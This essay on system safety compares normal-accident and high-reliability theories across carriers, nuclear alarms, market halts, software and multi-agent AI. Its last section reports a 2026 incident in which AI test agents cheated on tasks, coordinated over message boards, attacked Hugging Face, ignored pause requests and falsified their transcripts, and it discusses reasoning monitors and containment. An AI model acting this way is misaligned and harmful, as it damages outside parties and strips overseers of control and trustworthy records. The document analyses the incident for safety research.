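### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that do dangerous work but hardly ever have serious accidents. Roberts suggested calling an organisation a high-reliability organisation if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. The Berkeley group studied aircraft carriers, US air traffic control and a Californian nuclear plant, and Weick helped develop their observations into a general theory.

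On an aircraft carrier, jets land on a short, moving deck and stop by catching a cable, which the crew must adjust for each plane. At least three people share control of that setting, and an officer called the air boss oversees them. Routine work follows the Navy's chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. In an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions. If the theory is right, premise 4 is false, because the same organisation can use central command and local discretion at different times.

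Leveson and colleagues reply that the sailor's authority works because the sailor can abort a landing but cannot order one. Aborting is almost always safe because there is little other traffic around a carrier. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly towards a plane taking off from a crossing runway, and such near misses have happened.

Their reply suggests that local discretion is safest when one person can put the system into a safe state without knowing what is happening elsewhere. The operators at Three Mile Island could not do this, since they had reason to fear both cutting the water supply and leaving it on.

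Another weakness in the evidence is that the researchers chose organisations with good safety records, so their findings do not show that the habits they observed produced those records. Someone who interviewed only centenarians might find that most of them eat breakfast, without learning whether breakfast helps people live longer.

The organisations were also unusual. La Porte and a colleague, Paula Consolini, wrote that the organisations' staff knew almost everything technical about their work, whereas Perrow was concerned with systems that nobody fully understands. Air traffic control had barely changed in 30 years. The researchers watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could postpone flying in bad weather without serious consequences. In a war, the captain might have to launch anyway.

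The Berkeley studies show that central command and local discretion can coexist, which Perrow's premise seems to rule out. They are much weaker evidence that the combination would work in systems as complex and tightly coupled as those Perrow had in mind.

### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the US nuclear arsenal because the absence of an accidental nuclear war seemed to support the high-reliability school. He then searched the archives for occasions when safety had depended on luck.

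One such accident happened on the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots were not expecting any practice alerts, so they believed war had begun. Duluth reported the mistake in time for an officer to drive onto the runway, flashing his lights, and stop the planes.

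Another case supports premise 3. The US Air Force kept a bomber flying near Thule, Greenland, to watch a radar station that would warn of a missile attack. If the station went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or its communications had failed. In January 1968, a bomber on this patrol crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan pointed out that a nuclear explosion could have destroyed the station and looked like the start of a Soviet attack, so the flights could have caused a very dangerous false alarm even though they were meant to guard against false alarms.

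Sagan later described three ways backups can make a system less safe. Backups add complexity, lead each person to assume that somebody else will catch a mistake, and lead managers to run the system faster. Similarly, a driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely.

Leveson and colleagues observe that both sides can cite Sagan's near misses as evidence, since they may show either that the country was lucky or that its defences worked. Suppose there were 20 serious false alarms. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war every time would be only about 12 per cent, but if each had a 1 in 100 chance, it would be about 82 per cent. The absence of war therefore makes the higher estimate less likely, but even the lower one implies a frightening risk of war, about 18 per cent.

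How each alarm ended is more informative than the number of alarms. At Volk Field, the last safeguard was an officer in a car, and nobody had designed the system to depend on him. That favours Sagan's reading, although it also shows that people can sometimes stop an accident in ways the designers did not plan.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson and colleagues argue that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A reliable component does what its specification requires, while a safe system avoids unacceptable losses. A chemical plant, for example, may reliably meet its production targets while poisoning people who live nearby. Reactors of Chernobyl's design had a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures.

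The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed without any component failing. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that its software turned off the engines too early. The spacecraft's legs produced brief false signals as they unfolded during the descent, which engineers knew was normal. The software treated these signals as a landing, as its specification required. A second computer running the same software would also have turned off the engines too early.

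Backups protect against random failures much better than against design mistakes. They can also fail along with the part they back up, or encourage people to take risks. The space shuttle Challenger had a second O-ring, a rubber seal, in case the first failed. Managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the backup, but the failure of the first ring caused the second to fail too.

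Perrow is right about backups, but premise 3 is too broad if it covers every safeguard. Leveson and colleagues list measures that can reduce complexity, such as replacing a hazardous material with a harmless one or shaping plugs so nobody can connect them wrongly. They regard backups as among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe.

Leveson and colleagues recommend treating safety as a problem of control. Engineers would start with rules for the whole system, such as "the power must never be on while the access door is open". They would then work out who or what enforces each rule, and what information is needed to enforce it. The same method can cover managers and regulators. When Leveson and colleagues modelled NASA's plans to return to the Moon, they found that trying to speed up development would shorten the schedule by less than 2 per cent but seriously harm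 safety.

That result comes from a model, so it does not prove that the method prevents accidents. Somebody also has to think of the right rules. An engineer who had thought to make the lander's software ignore signals from the unfolding legs would already have foreseen the dangerous interaction. The method makes people more likely to find such interactions, but premise 1 still applies to those that nobody finds. Accidents are even harder to prevent in stock markets, because no chief engineer has authority over all the firms whose programs trade there.

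### Inside a trading firm

In *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, Min and Borch (2022) examined how well the two theories fit automated markets. With colleagues, they conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020. They looked most closely at Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff that uses machine learning to trade futures in Chicago. They interviewed 18 people there, visited three times and read 324 pages of internal documents, including incident reports.

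In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the transatlantic cables that Tyler Capital used to supervise its Chicago trading system. The network company had laid the cables far apart so that one accident would be unlikely to damage both. The trading program could continue because it ran on a computer near the exchange, but staff in London could no longer monitor it closely.

The head of trading switched to a slower monitoring tool supplied by the exchange and decided it was not good enough. He used the firm's kill switch to stop all its trading, although the program had not malfunctioned. The response took just under 30 minutes. When the cables were working again about 12 hours later, staff checked the system and every order, then reviewed how they had handled the incident.

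In 2018, the firm paid lawyers to test it with an imaginary disaster. In the scenario, several of its trading strategies interacted, built up huge positions and caused a market panic while the monitoring system was faulty. The staff had to relax some of the program's controls to make the scenario possible. The lawyers judged the protections extremely strong, but the firm still tightened some of its monitoring procedures.

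Min and Borch see these as the habits of a high-reliability organisation and want other trading firms to adopt them. But they also found that although a kill switch gives each firm a safe state, the market as a whole can become less safe if many firms use theirs at once.

During the Flash Crash, for example, the New York Stock Exchange's public price feed ran more than 20 seconds late for several shares, while the feed it sold directly to trading firms was only about 0.008 seconds late. Many firms' programs compared the two and stopped trading when they disagreed. This was a sensible precaution against bad data, but it removed buyers from a falling market. The regulators did not think these pauses played a dominant role, though later researchers cited by Min and Borch give them more importance.

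Min and Borch conclude that Perrow's theory describes the market well and that high-reliability habits can still help individual firms. Their fieldwork supports the second claim only weakly. It shows that one firm, Tyler Capital, took safety seriously, but it does not compare accident rates at careful and careless firms. Tyler Capital also let them name it, and its managers hoped to set an example for the industry. Even its response took nearly 30 minutes, and Knight's whole accident lasted only about 45 minutes.

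The evidence for Perrow's argument is stronger at the level of the market, although much of it comes from official reports on the Flash Crash rather than the interviews. It also suggests an addition to his argument, which is that even if every organisation solved the dilemma in premise 4, their separate safety measures could still combine to cause an accident.

As one remedy, Min and Borch consider requiring market makers to stay in the market when prices fall. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement requires market makers in derivatives, such as futures, to be present for only half of a normal trading day. A stricter rule would weaken premise 2 by preserving some of the market's slack, but market makers would lose more money in a crash and would probably charge wider spreads on ordinary days. They would also need an exemption for emergencies like Tyler Capital's.

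### Halting individual securities

Trading halts also count against premise 2, because they give people time to find out what is happening and place new bids. But investors can't trade during a halt, which may be when they most need to. The five-second pause in 2010 seems to have helped, but later halts have had mixed results.

The trading pauses for individual securities that US exchanges introduced after the Flash Crash faced a severe test on 24 August 2015. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that the E-mini fell to its 5 per cent limit before the stock market opened. The summary in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* shows that few buyers were waiting when the market opened at 9:30. In exchange-traded funds (ETFs) such as SPY, the number of shares bid for or offered near the current price was more than 90 per cent below normal, just as trading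 volume jumped.

Arbitrageurs normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of the shares it owns, but on the morning of 24 August they often lacked reliable share prices. The New York Stock Exchange opens trading in some shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened trading in only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 19 per cent of ETFs fell by 20 per cent or more.

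On 24 August 2015, the exchanges paused trading 1,278 times. Of those pauses, 1,058 were in 327 ETFs and similar products, about three each, while 80 per cent of such products had none. One pause was therefore often not enough to restore orderly trading. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy attribute the ETF pauses to a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of liquidity. Funds that usually moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to be affected.

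The late openings also interfered with another safeguard. Trading halts across the whole US stock market when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below its previous close. The official index used Friday's closing price for any New York share that had not opened there yet, even if it was already trading elsewhere. If half the index by value had fallen 8 per cent while the other half still showed Friday's prices, the index would appear to have fallen only 4 per cent.

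The official index fell by at most 5.2 per cent that morning, so there was no market-wide halt. SPY fell 7.8 per cent, and the current prices of the shares it owned implied a fall of 8 per cent. A market-wide halt might not have helped, but the decision whether to halt trading should not have depended on Friday's prices. This is good evidence for premise 3, because one safety procedure supplied misleading information to another.

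The exchanges later changed how they restart trading after a pause. Under a rule approved by the SEC, a pause continues until the exchange that lists the security has reopened trading in it (Federal Register, 2017). This should prevent trading from resuming elsewhere without a reliable opening price, but it may also make investors wait longer to sell.

*Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (Brugler and Linton, 2014) found that halting trading in a share may not improve trading in that share, but helps stop poor trading conditions from spreading to others in a falling market. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes*, a study of US halts, found effects on related shares that were still trading. Because it examined large price jumps together with the halts that followed, it is hard to tell how much of those effects came from the halts themselves.

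### Selling before a halt

A halt can also affect a market before it begins. Suppose a fund is willing to hold $10 million of shares if it can sell at any time, but only $8 million if it might be unable to sell for 15 minutes while news keeps arriving. As the index falls toward the level that triggers a halt, the fund sells $2 million of shares. Other investors do the same, and their sales make the halt more likely by pushing the index closer to that level. Traders call this positive feedback the magnet effect.

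Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model of a market with and without a halt rule. In the model, the rule makes prices much more volatile near the threshold that triggers a halt, and makes large falls more likely. In an earlier version, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) concluded that the rule makes the market more likely to reach the threshold.

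They then tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, according to MIT Sloan. As the market moved closer to a halt, volatility and trading volume rose, and the rise in volatility accelerated near the threshold. This fits the model but does not prove that the rule caused the pattern. When a market has fallen nearly 7 per cent in a day, there has usually been terrible news, which could make it volatile even without the rule.

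China's stock market seemed to provide an example in January 2016. A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. Both halts occurred on 4 January, the rule's first day, and again on 7 January, when trading lasted less than half an hour. The authorities then suspended the rule after four trading days.

After the first halt, a further fall of about two percentage points would close the market, so investors had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* found that prices of Chinese index futures were more likely to fall when a halt was close. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concluded that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. But the halts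 occurred on only two days, and investors were also worried about the economy and the expected end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. The rule probably made the falls worse, but it is difficult to say by how much.

The United States had triggered its market-wide halt only once before 2020, in October 1997. It then did so four times in ten days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Studies of those halts disagree:

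- Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, reported by Markets Media, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt, which is the opposite of the magnet effect. Selling pressure eased after trading resumed.
- *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found higher volatility and wider spreads immediately after the market reopened, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen furthest.
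- Hui Chen told MIT Sloan that the market had shown no obvious signs of dysfunction as it approached the halts and would probably have been fine without them.

The federation has an interest in the result because it represents exchanges, which generally operate these rules. That is a reason to check its work, but not to dismiss it. Four halts in a single crisis are too few for any of these studies to show whether halts usually help.

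Chen's most useful advice is to set the threshold by how much a market normally moves. If daily changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent, the market will finish at least 5 per cent down on about one day in 44. If the standard deviation is 1 per cent, such a fall should almost never happen, although real markets have more large falls than the normal distribution predicts. The same 5 per cent rule could therefore interrupt trading regularly in one country and only in emergencies in another. Chen also recommends looking for direct signs that trading has become disorderly, instead of relying only on the price.

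### Trading in batches

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time during the day. In 2015, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, in which exchanges would instead collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and match them all at one price. Their main aim was to end the arms race for speed among trading firms, but batches would also loosen the coupling between programs.

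Batch auctions would slow the chain of stop orders among the three shareholders. The original sale of 200 shares could take place at $9.90 and trigger the first stop order, which would have to wait for the next auction. The second and third would each wait for another. The chain would take at least three tenths of a second, and other programs could enter new bids before each auction.

Batch auctions therefore weaken premise 2, but mostly for machines. No person could understand the situation and enter a sensible bid in a tenth of a second. Auctions a minute apart would give people more time, but sellers would wait up to a minute without knowing their price. If related markets kept trading continuously, arbitrageurs would also find it harder to keep prices consistent across markets.

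Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches several seconds apart until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. A large stock market can evidently work with batches, but that does not show that they prevent crashes. The main price fall in the 2010 crash lasted several minutes, and auctions every tenth of a second would not have brought back buyers who had already decided to leave.

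### Limits and barriers in software

Software engineers can loosen coupling more directly because one company often controls both sides of a connection. Limiting retries undermines premise 2 by preventing the extra load that sustains a metastable failure, which gives operators more time to find the original fault. However, some requests then fail that would have succeeded on another attempt.

A limit on the total number of retries can have little effect until a service is in trouble, when extra requests could do the most harm. Suppose a service allows one retry for every ten original requests. On an ordinary day, when 1 per cent of requests fail, it can allow a retry for every failed request. If 30 per cent fail, it can allow retries for only a third of them.

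Isolation weakens premise 1 by reducing the number of components that can affect one another. Suppose a company has eight servers, and one customer's program sends a faulty request that crashes every server it reaches. The program keeps retrying on other servers until it has crashed all those available to it. The table compares three ways to assign customers to servers, assuming the company spreads its customers evenly.

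| Arrangement | Customers who lose every server | Customers who lose one of their two servers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can use all eight servers | 100% | Not applicable |
| Four separate pairs of servers | 25% | 0% |
| Customers spread across all 28 possible pairs | 4% | 43% |

AWS engineers call the last arrangement shuffle sharding. Its advantage depends on customers being able to manage with one server when the other fails. A busy customer also cannot use the other six servers, even if they are idle, so the company may have to buy more equipment. Shuffle sharding does not protect against a faulty update that reaches every server.

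Programmers also build circuit breakers into software. After several requests to a service fail, the program stops calling it for a while, then tries again with a few requests. This gives the service time to recover, but a badly chosen limit can cut off a working service, much as AWS's load balancers removed healthy computers in October 2025.

Barriers only work if engineers know about all the connections that cross them. AWS keeps its regions separate so that a failure in one should not stop another, and many services elsewhere did keep running during that outage. But a defect in Redshift's logins had created an unintended connection between regions, which let the failure spread.

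## AI agents as components

Redshift's dependence on northern Virginia was a defect that stayed the same, so engineers could find and remove it. AI agents, however, can form new connections while they run. An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by choosing its own steps. Most recent agents choose these steps using a language model, which is a program trained on huge amounts of text. They can also use other software and exchange messages. A protective relay disconnects a plant at a preset voltage, but an agent's next step may depend on its training, what has happened so far and messages from other agents.

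Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe three ways in which groups of agents can fail:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two driverless cars each wait for the other at a junction.
- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when two shopping agents bid each other up for the last ticket.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

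They add seven factors that can lead to these failures. The examples in the table are simpler than theirs.

| Factor | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another does not | A buyer's agent cannot tell whether a seller's agent is bluffing |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or one link changes the whole group | A wrong delivery date passes from agent to agent |
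| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours bad behaviour | Customers keep the agents that haggle most ruthlessly |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | Two pricing agents keep reacting to each other's increases |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises that others rely on | Two agents miss a deal that would help both owners |
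| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | Each agent can do one step of a job, and together they finish it |
| Multi-agent security | Having many agents creates new openings for attackers | An attacker splits a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces |

Hammond and colleagues rely mostly on argument, which they illustrate with real events, earlier research and some experiments of their own. Their claim that tolerable errors could compound in a network of agents relies partly on Buldyrev's model of paired networks and Kirilenko's study of the Flash Crash. Both are good evidence that the mechanism exists, but neither involved agents that plan or talk to one another.

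*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) presents two openly imagined scenarios, one about social welfare and one about a smart grid, which uses software to balance the supply of electricity with demand. In the grid scenario, trading agents copy one another's trades, collude without an agreement, and develop ways of communicating. A scenario like this can identify a type of failure worth testing for, but it can't show how likely that failure is.

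### Traders that learn to hold back

The two Amazon booksellers' programs kept the same rules while the price of the fly book climbed. Programs that learn can change their rules in response to one another. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated what such programs might do in a market. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the set-up as a repeated version of a market model that Albert Kyle published in 1985. In Kyle's model, an informed trader knows what an asset is worth, other people trade for unrelated reasons, and the price depends on everyone's combined orders. The informed trader has a reason to trade less, because a large order moves the price and reveals what the trader knows.

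Suppose two informed traders, A and B, know that a share costs $12 less than it is worth. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| A buys | B buys | Final price is too low by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3,000 | $6.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,500 | 3,000 | $4.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | $4.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |

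They earn the most in total if both hold back, but each could earn more by buying extra shares while the other holds back. Ordinary competition leads them to the last row, where neither can gain by changing its own order if the other doesn't. Everyone else is better off there, because the price is closer to what the share is worth.

The simulated traders used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a score for each action in each situation, usually picks the action with the highest score, and updates that score based on the result. The traders had no agreement and did not communicate, yet their profits settled above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues identify two mechanisms that produce this outcome.

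The first is a price trigger. The programs limit their trading until a price movement suggests that one of them has traded heavily. They then all trade heavily for a while, which wipes out the gain from trading heavily first. This works when many investors pay little attention to information about the asset's value and random trading is low, because an unusual price is then a fairly clear sign of what a rival did.

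In other conditions, the cause is a flaw in how the programs learn. Suppose heavy buying usually pays well but loses money the first few times because of unrelated orders. The program gives heavy buying a low score and stops trying it, so the score never recovers. If cautious buying gets a score that is too high, the program keeps choosing it and soon corrects the score. Bad luck costs more on a large order, so the lasting mistakes tend to be those that discourage heavy trading. The result looks much the same as when programs punish one another, though none is doing so here.

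Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement. This matters in court, since competition law often depends on whether firms agreed, but it matters less to the investors who trade at worse prices. The result also fits the definition of an unintended joint failure, because it depends on the programs learning together and nobody designed them to cooperate.

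The experiment used simple learning programs in a simplified market, and real traders may behave differently. New firms could also enter a real market and profit by trading more heavily than the others. Still, the study shows that preventing agents from exchanging messages may not stop them from coordinating, because they can all see the price. It also supports Hammond and colleagues' complaint that developers test AI systems in isolation, because testing one learning trader against opponents with fixed rules would probably never reveal this coordination.

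### Do errors grow as agents talk?

Language-model agents often work in teams, where one agent's answer becomes part of the next agent's instructions. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six popular systems for building such teams by planting the same error in each, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six, every agent eventually repeated the error or relied on it, even in some teams where one agent's job was to review the others' work.

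In two systems, a central agent hands out work to the others. An error planted in the central agent reached the whole team, but one planted in a worker reached only 9.7 per cent in one system and 15.9 per cent in the other. The central agent can therefore block errors as well as spread them.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model much like those for infectious diseases. In each round, an agent has a probability *β* of picking up the error from each affected agent whose messages it reads, and an affected agent has a probability *δ* of dropping it. If every agent reads the messages of *k* others, the error grows at first when

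*βk* > *δ*.

The ratio *βk*/*δ* corresponds to *r* in the branching process, because an affected agent passes the error to about *βk* others per round for an average of 1/*δ* rounds. In teams where agents talk directly to one another, the researchers estimated *β* at 0.37 and *δ* at 0.025. If each agent reads three others, *r* is about 44. Unless agents became better at dropping errors, *β* would have to fall from 0.37 to under 0.01 to bring *r* below 1.

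These figures probably exaggerate the danger from ordinary mistakes. The researchers put the error in the first agent's own instructions, which agents are trained to follow, and the other agents may have had no way to check whether the data had really moved.

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied the mistakes that language models make by themselves. They ran 500 chains of agents on questions from ten fields, using three models. Each agent saw the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. In chains of three, a score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents seem to have lost some correct material along with the errors.

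The two results are compatible because a model can often correct another model's mistake about chemistry from its own training, but not a false statement about where a company keeps its data. Errors are therefore most likely to spread when the agents that receive them have no independent way to check them. A language model judge produced part of the score in Jamshidi and colleagues' study, and it may have overlooked errors that it would have made itself.

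In a larger study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. They report that teams of agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator. These figures count errors in the agents' working steps, not in their final results. Teams of separate agents succeeded on 37.0 per cent of tasks on average and single agents on 46.6 per cent, so the teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents. The agents in these teams never saw one another's work, so the 17.2 figure cannot measure errors spreading from agent to agent.

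When Kim, Gu and colleagues took other features of the teams into account, error amplification did not significantly predict performance (*p* = 0.658). The type of task mattered more. Teams with a coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than single agents at financial analysis, where agents could look at revenue, costs and the market separately. These teams did 50.3 per cent worse than single agents on a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones.

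### Many agents, few models

Using a second AI model to check the first is useful only if the two make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared mistakes more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing old models with more accurate ones may therefore reduce the variety of mistakes.

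The researchers also simulated a job market in which every employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20 per cent got none, even though each employer's decision might look reasonable on its own.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, found a similar pattern in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On 568 yes-or-no questions about the future, the correlations between the models' errors were 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Some of the answers had probably leaked into the models' training data.

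That is weaker evidence of a shared fault than it looks. If an event with a 10 per cent chance happens, every forecaster who correctly gave it 10 per cent is wrong by 90 points in the same direction, so three perfect forecasters would have perfectly correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a related argument about tests in general. It argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, which would also tend to fail on the same hard questions. The objection is weaker against the finding about wrong answers, although a badly worded question could lead independent models to the same wrong answer.

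For someone who relies on several models, the risk that they will fail together matters more than why they agree. A bank that uses three models to assess whether a loan is safe gets little protection if all three are wrong about the same unusual borrower.

#### The quantitative funds of August 2007

Similar programs caused trouble in the stock market long before language models. In the week of 6 August 2007, many hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered sudden losses while the market as a whole looked fairly normal. These funds bought shares they expected to do well and bet against others, so that a general rise or fall in the market would hardly affect them.

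The funds' records were secret, so Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo calculated what a simple strategy of this kind would have earned in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*. The strategy bought shares that had recently done worse than the market and bet against those that had done better. The last column shows the result for a fund with $4 of purchases and $4 of bets against shares for every $1 of its own money.

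| Date | Basic strategy | With borrowed money |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.6% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.3% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.4% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +23.7% |

The fund with borrowed money would have lost about 25 per cent in three days. If it had held on, it would have ended the fourth day about 7 per cent down. Selling everything on the third evening would have made the 25 per cent loss permanent.

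Khandani and Lo think that at least one large fund sold its holdings quickly, possibly to raise cash after losses on mortgages and other credit. Its sales pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and closing its bets against other shares pushed up the prices of those that similar funds had also bet against. Those funds then reached their own limits on losses and made the same trades. Shared methods made all the funds vulnerable to the same shock, and forced sales spread it from one fund to the next. The rapid recovery on 10 August fits this account, since news about the companies would probably have had a more lasting effect, but the evidence is indirect.

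Financial regulators worry that AI could make such episodes more common. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and react in the same way under stress. It also said that a trading program could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make stress more likely. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators and central banks from major economies, is also concerned about correlated trading and reliance on a few suppliers. Its October 2025 report found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance.

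Neither body traced an actual market crash to AI agents. This is only slightly reassuring, because trading records identify the account behind an order but not the software used to choose it. An investigator could see that 50 firms sold at once without learning that they had all consulted the same model.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure their full ability, it ran them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning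 and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

| Date in 2026 | Events |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin leaving messages for one another. Staff notice some of this activity late in the month. |
| 4 to 5 July | Heavy activity by agents disables an internal service. The security team responds without knowing how much the agents are communicating, and its repairs erase the messages. |
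| 8 July | Testing resumes, and agents create a new message board the same day. |
| 11 July | Most of the agents then using the board take part in the attack. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19 to 20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the attack. |

The incident began with tasks that the agents could not finish. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Some of these were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI, 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat.

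Many of the agents soon had the answers they were supposed to find, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had found them. METR concludes that the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. The version OpenAI was using did not check how answers were found, so the intrusion could not have improved the agents' scores. They spent days on it because of a false assumption that they kept repeating to one another.

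### Cascade, common cause or shared goal?

The agents' search for ways to cheat looks mostly like a common-cause failure. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for shortcuts before they found one another. Another message board had appeared about five hours before the main one, and agents in training had started exchanging messages in May. Removing any single agent would have changed little, because many of them had the same model, the same training and similar tasks.

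The attack itself depended much more on communication. Agents passed on both goals and discoveries that others could not have made alone. In one case, an agent paused after writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to outside systems. Another agent then told it to go ahead within six minutes, and it did. Most of the 700 agents would probably not have attacked Hugging Face without the message board, so the attack resembled a cascade.

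But these agents had a plan, which a cascade doesn't need. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work traceable to that agent. Some agents ran experiments that might spoil their own task but would give the others information. The attack is best described as coordinated pursuit of a goal, although common causes produced the first participants and messages drew in the rest.

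Not all of the agents cooperated. Some ignored requests to pause and interfered with others' work, some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 1,200 were at most about 6 per cent of them. METR analysed only agents that had used the board, so its data cannot show how many others found it but did not post.

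The incident also had features of both a joint failure and an attack. As far as anyone knows, no one at OpenAI wanted the intrusion, so for the company it was an accident. But Hugging Face faced intruders that behaved like attackers, searching for weaknesses, sharing what they found and trying again when something failed. A defender who had planned only for random faults would have been badly unprepared.

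METR's investigation was independent in important ways but had limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. The investigators had to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The broad sequence is well supported because the two reports agree on it, but the counts are estimates.

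#### Containing agents that adapt

Engineers usually stop a cascade by cutting links between components. In this case, erasing the message board worked only briefly, because the agents replaced it the day testing resumed. Unlike disconnected power lines, capable agents can look for other ways to reach each other, so engineers have to block routes that nobody has used yet and keep checking that the barriers hold.

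Using more than one model also offered limited protection. Agents running an internal OpenAI model carried out most of the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Both models came from OpenAI, so the attack is weak evidence about mixing models from different companies.

Removing the shared motive may help more. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and is teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, the model was more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when given the instructions and controls used in the public version of ChatGPT. This is the company's own result, and the test covers a danger it already knew about.

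Faster detection would also have helped. Eight days passed between the attack on 11 July and the alert that exposed it, so, as in Ohio in 2003, people had time to act but lacked information. OpenAI had programs that check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not run them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of these programs would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

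That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI knew by then what to look for. Agents can also sometimes tamper with the records. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts and had succeeded, on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of those it evaluated. A monitor that reads transcripts would therefore need to check them against a second source, such as logs that the agents cannot alter.
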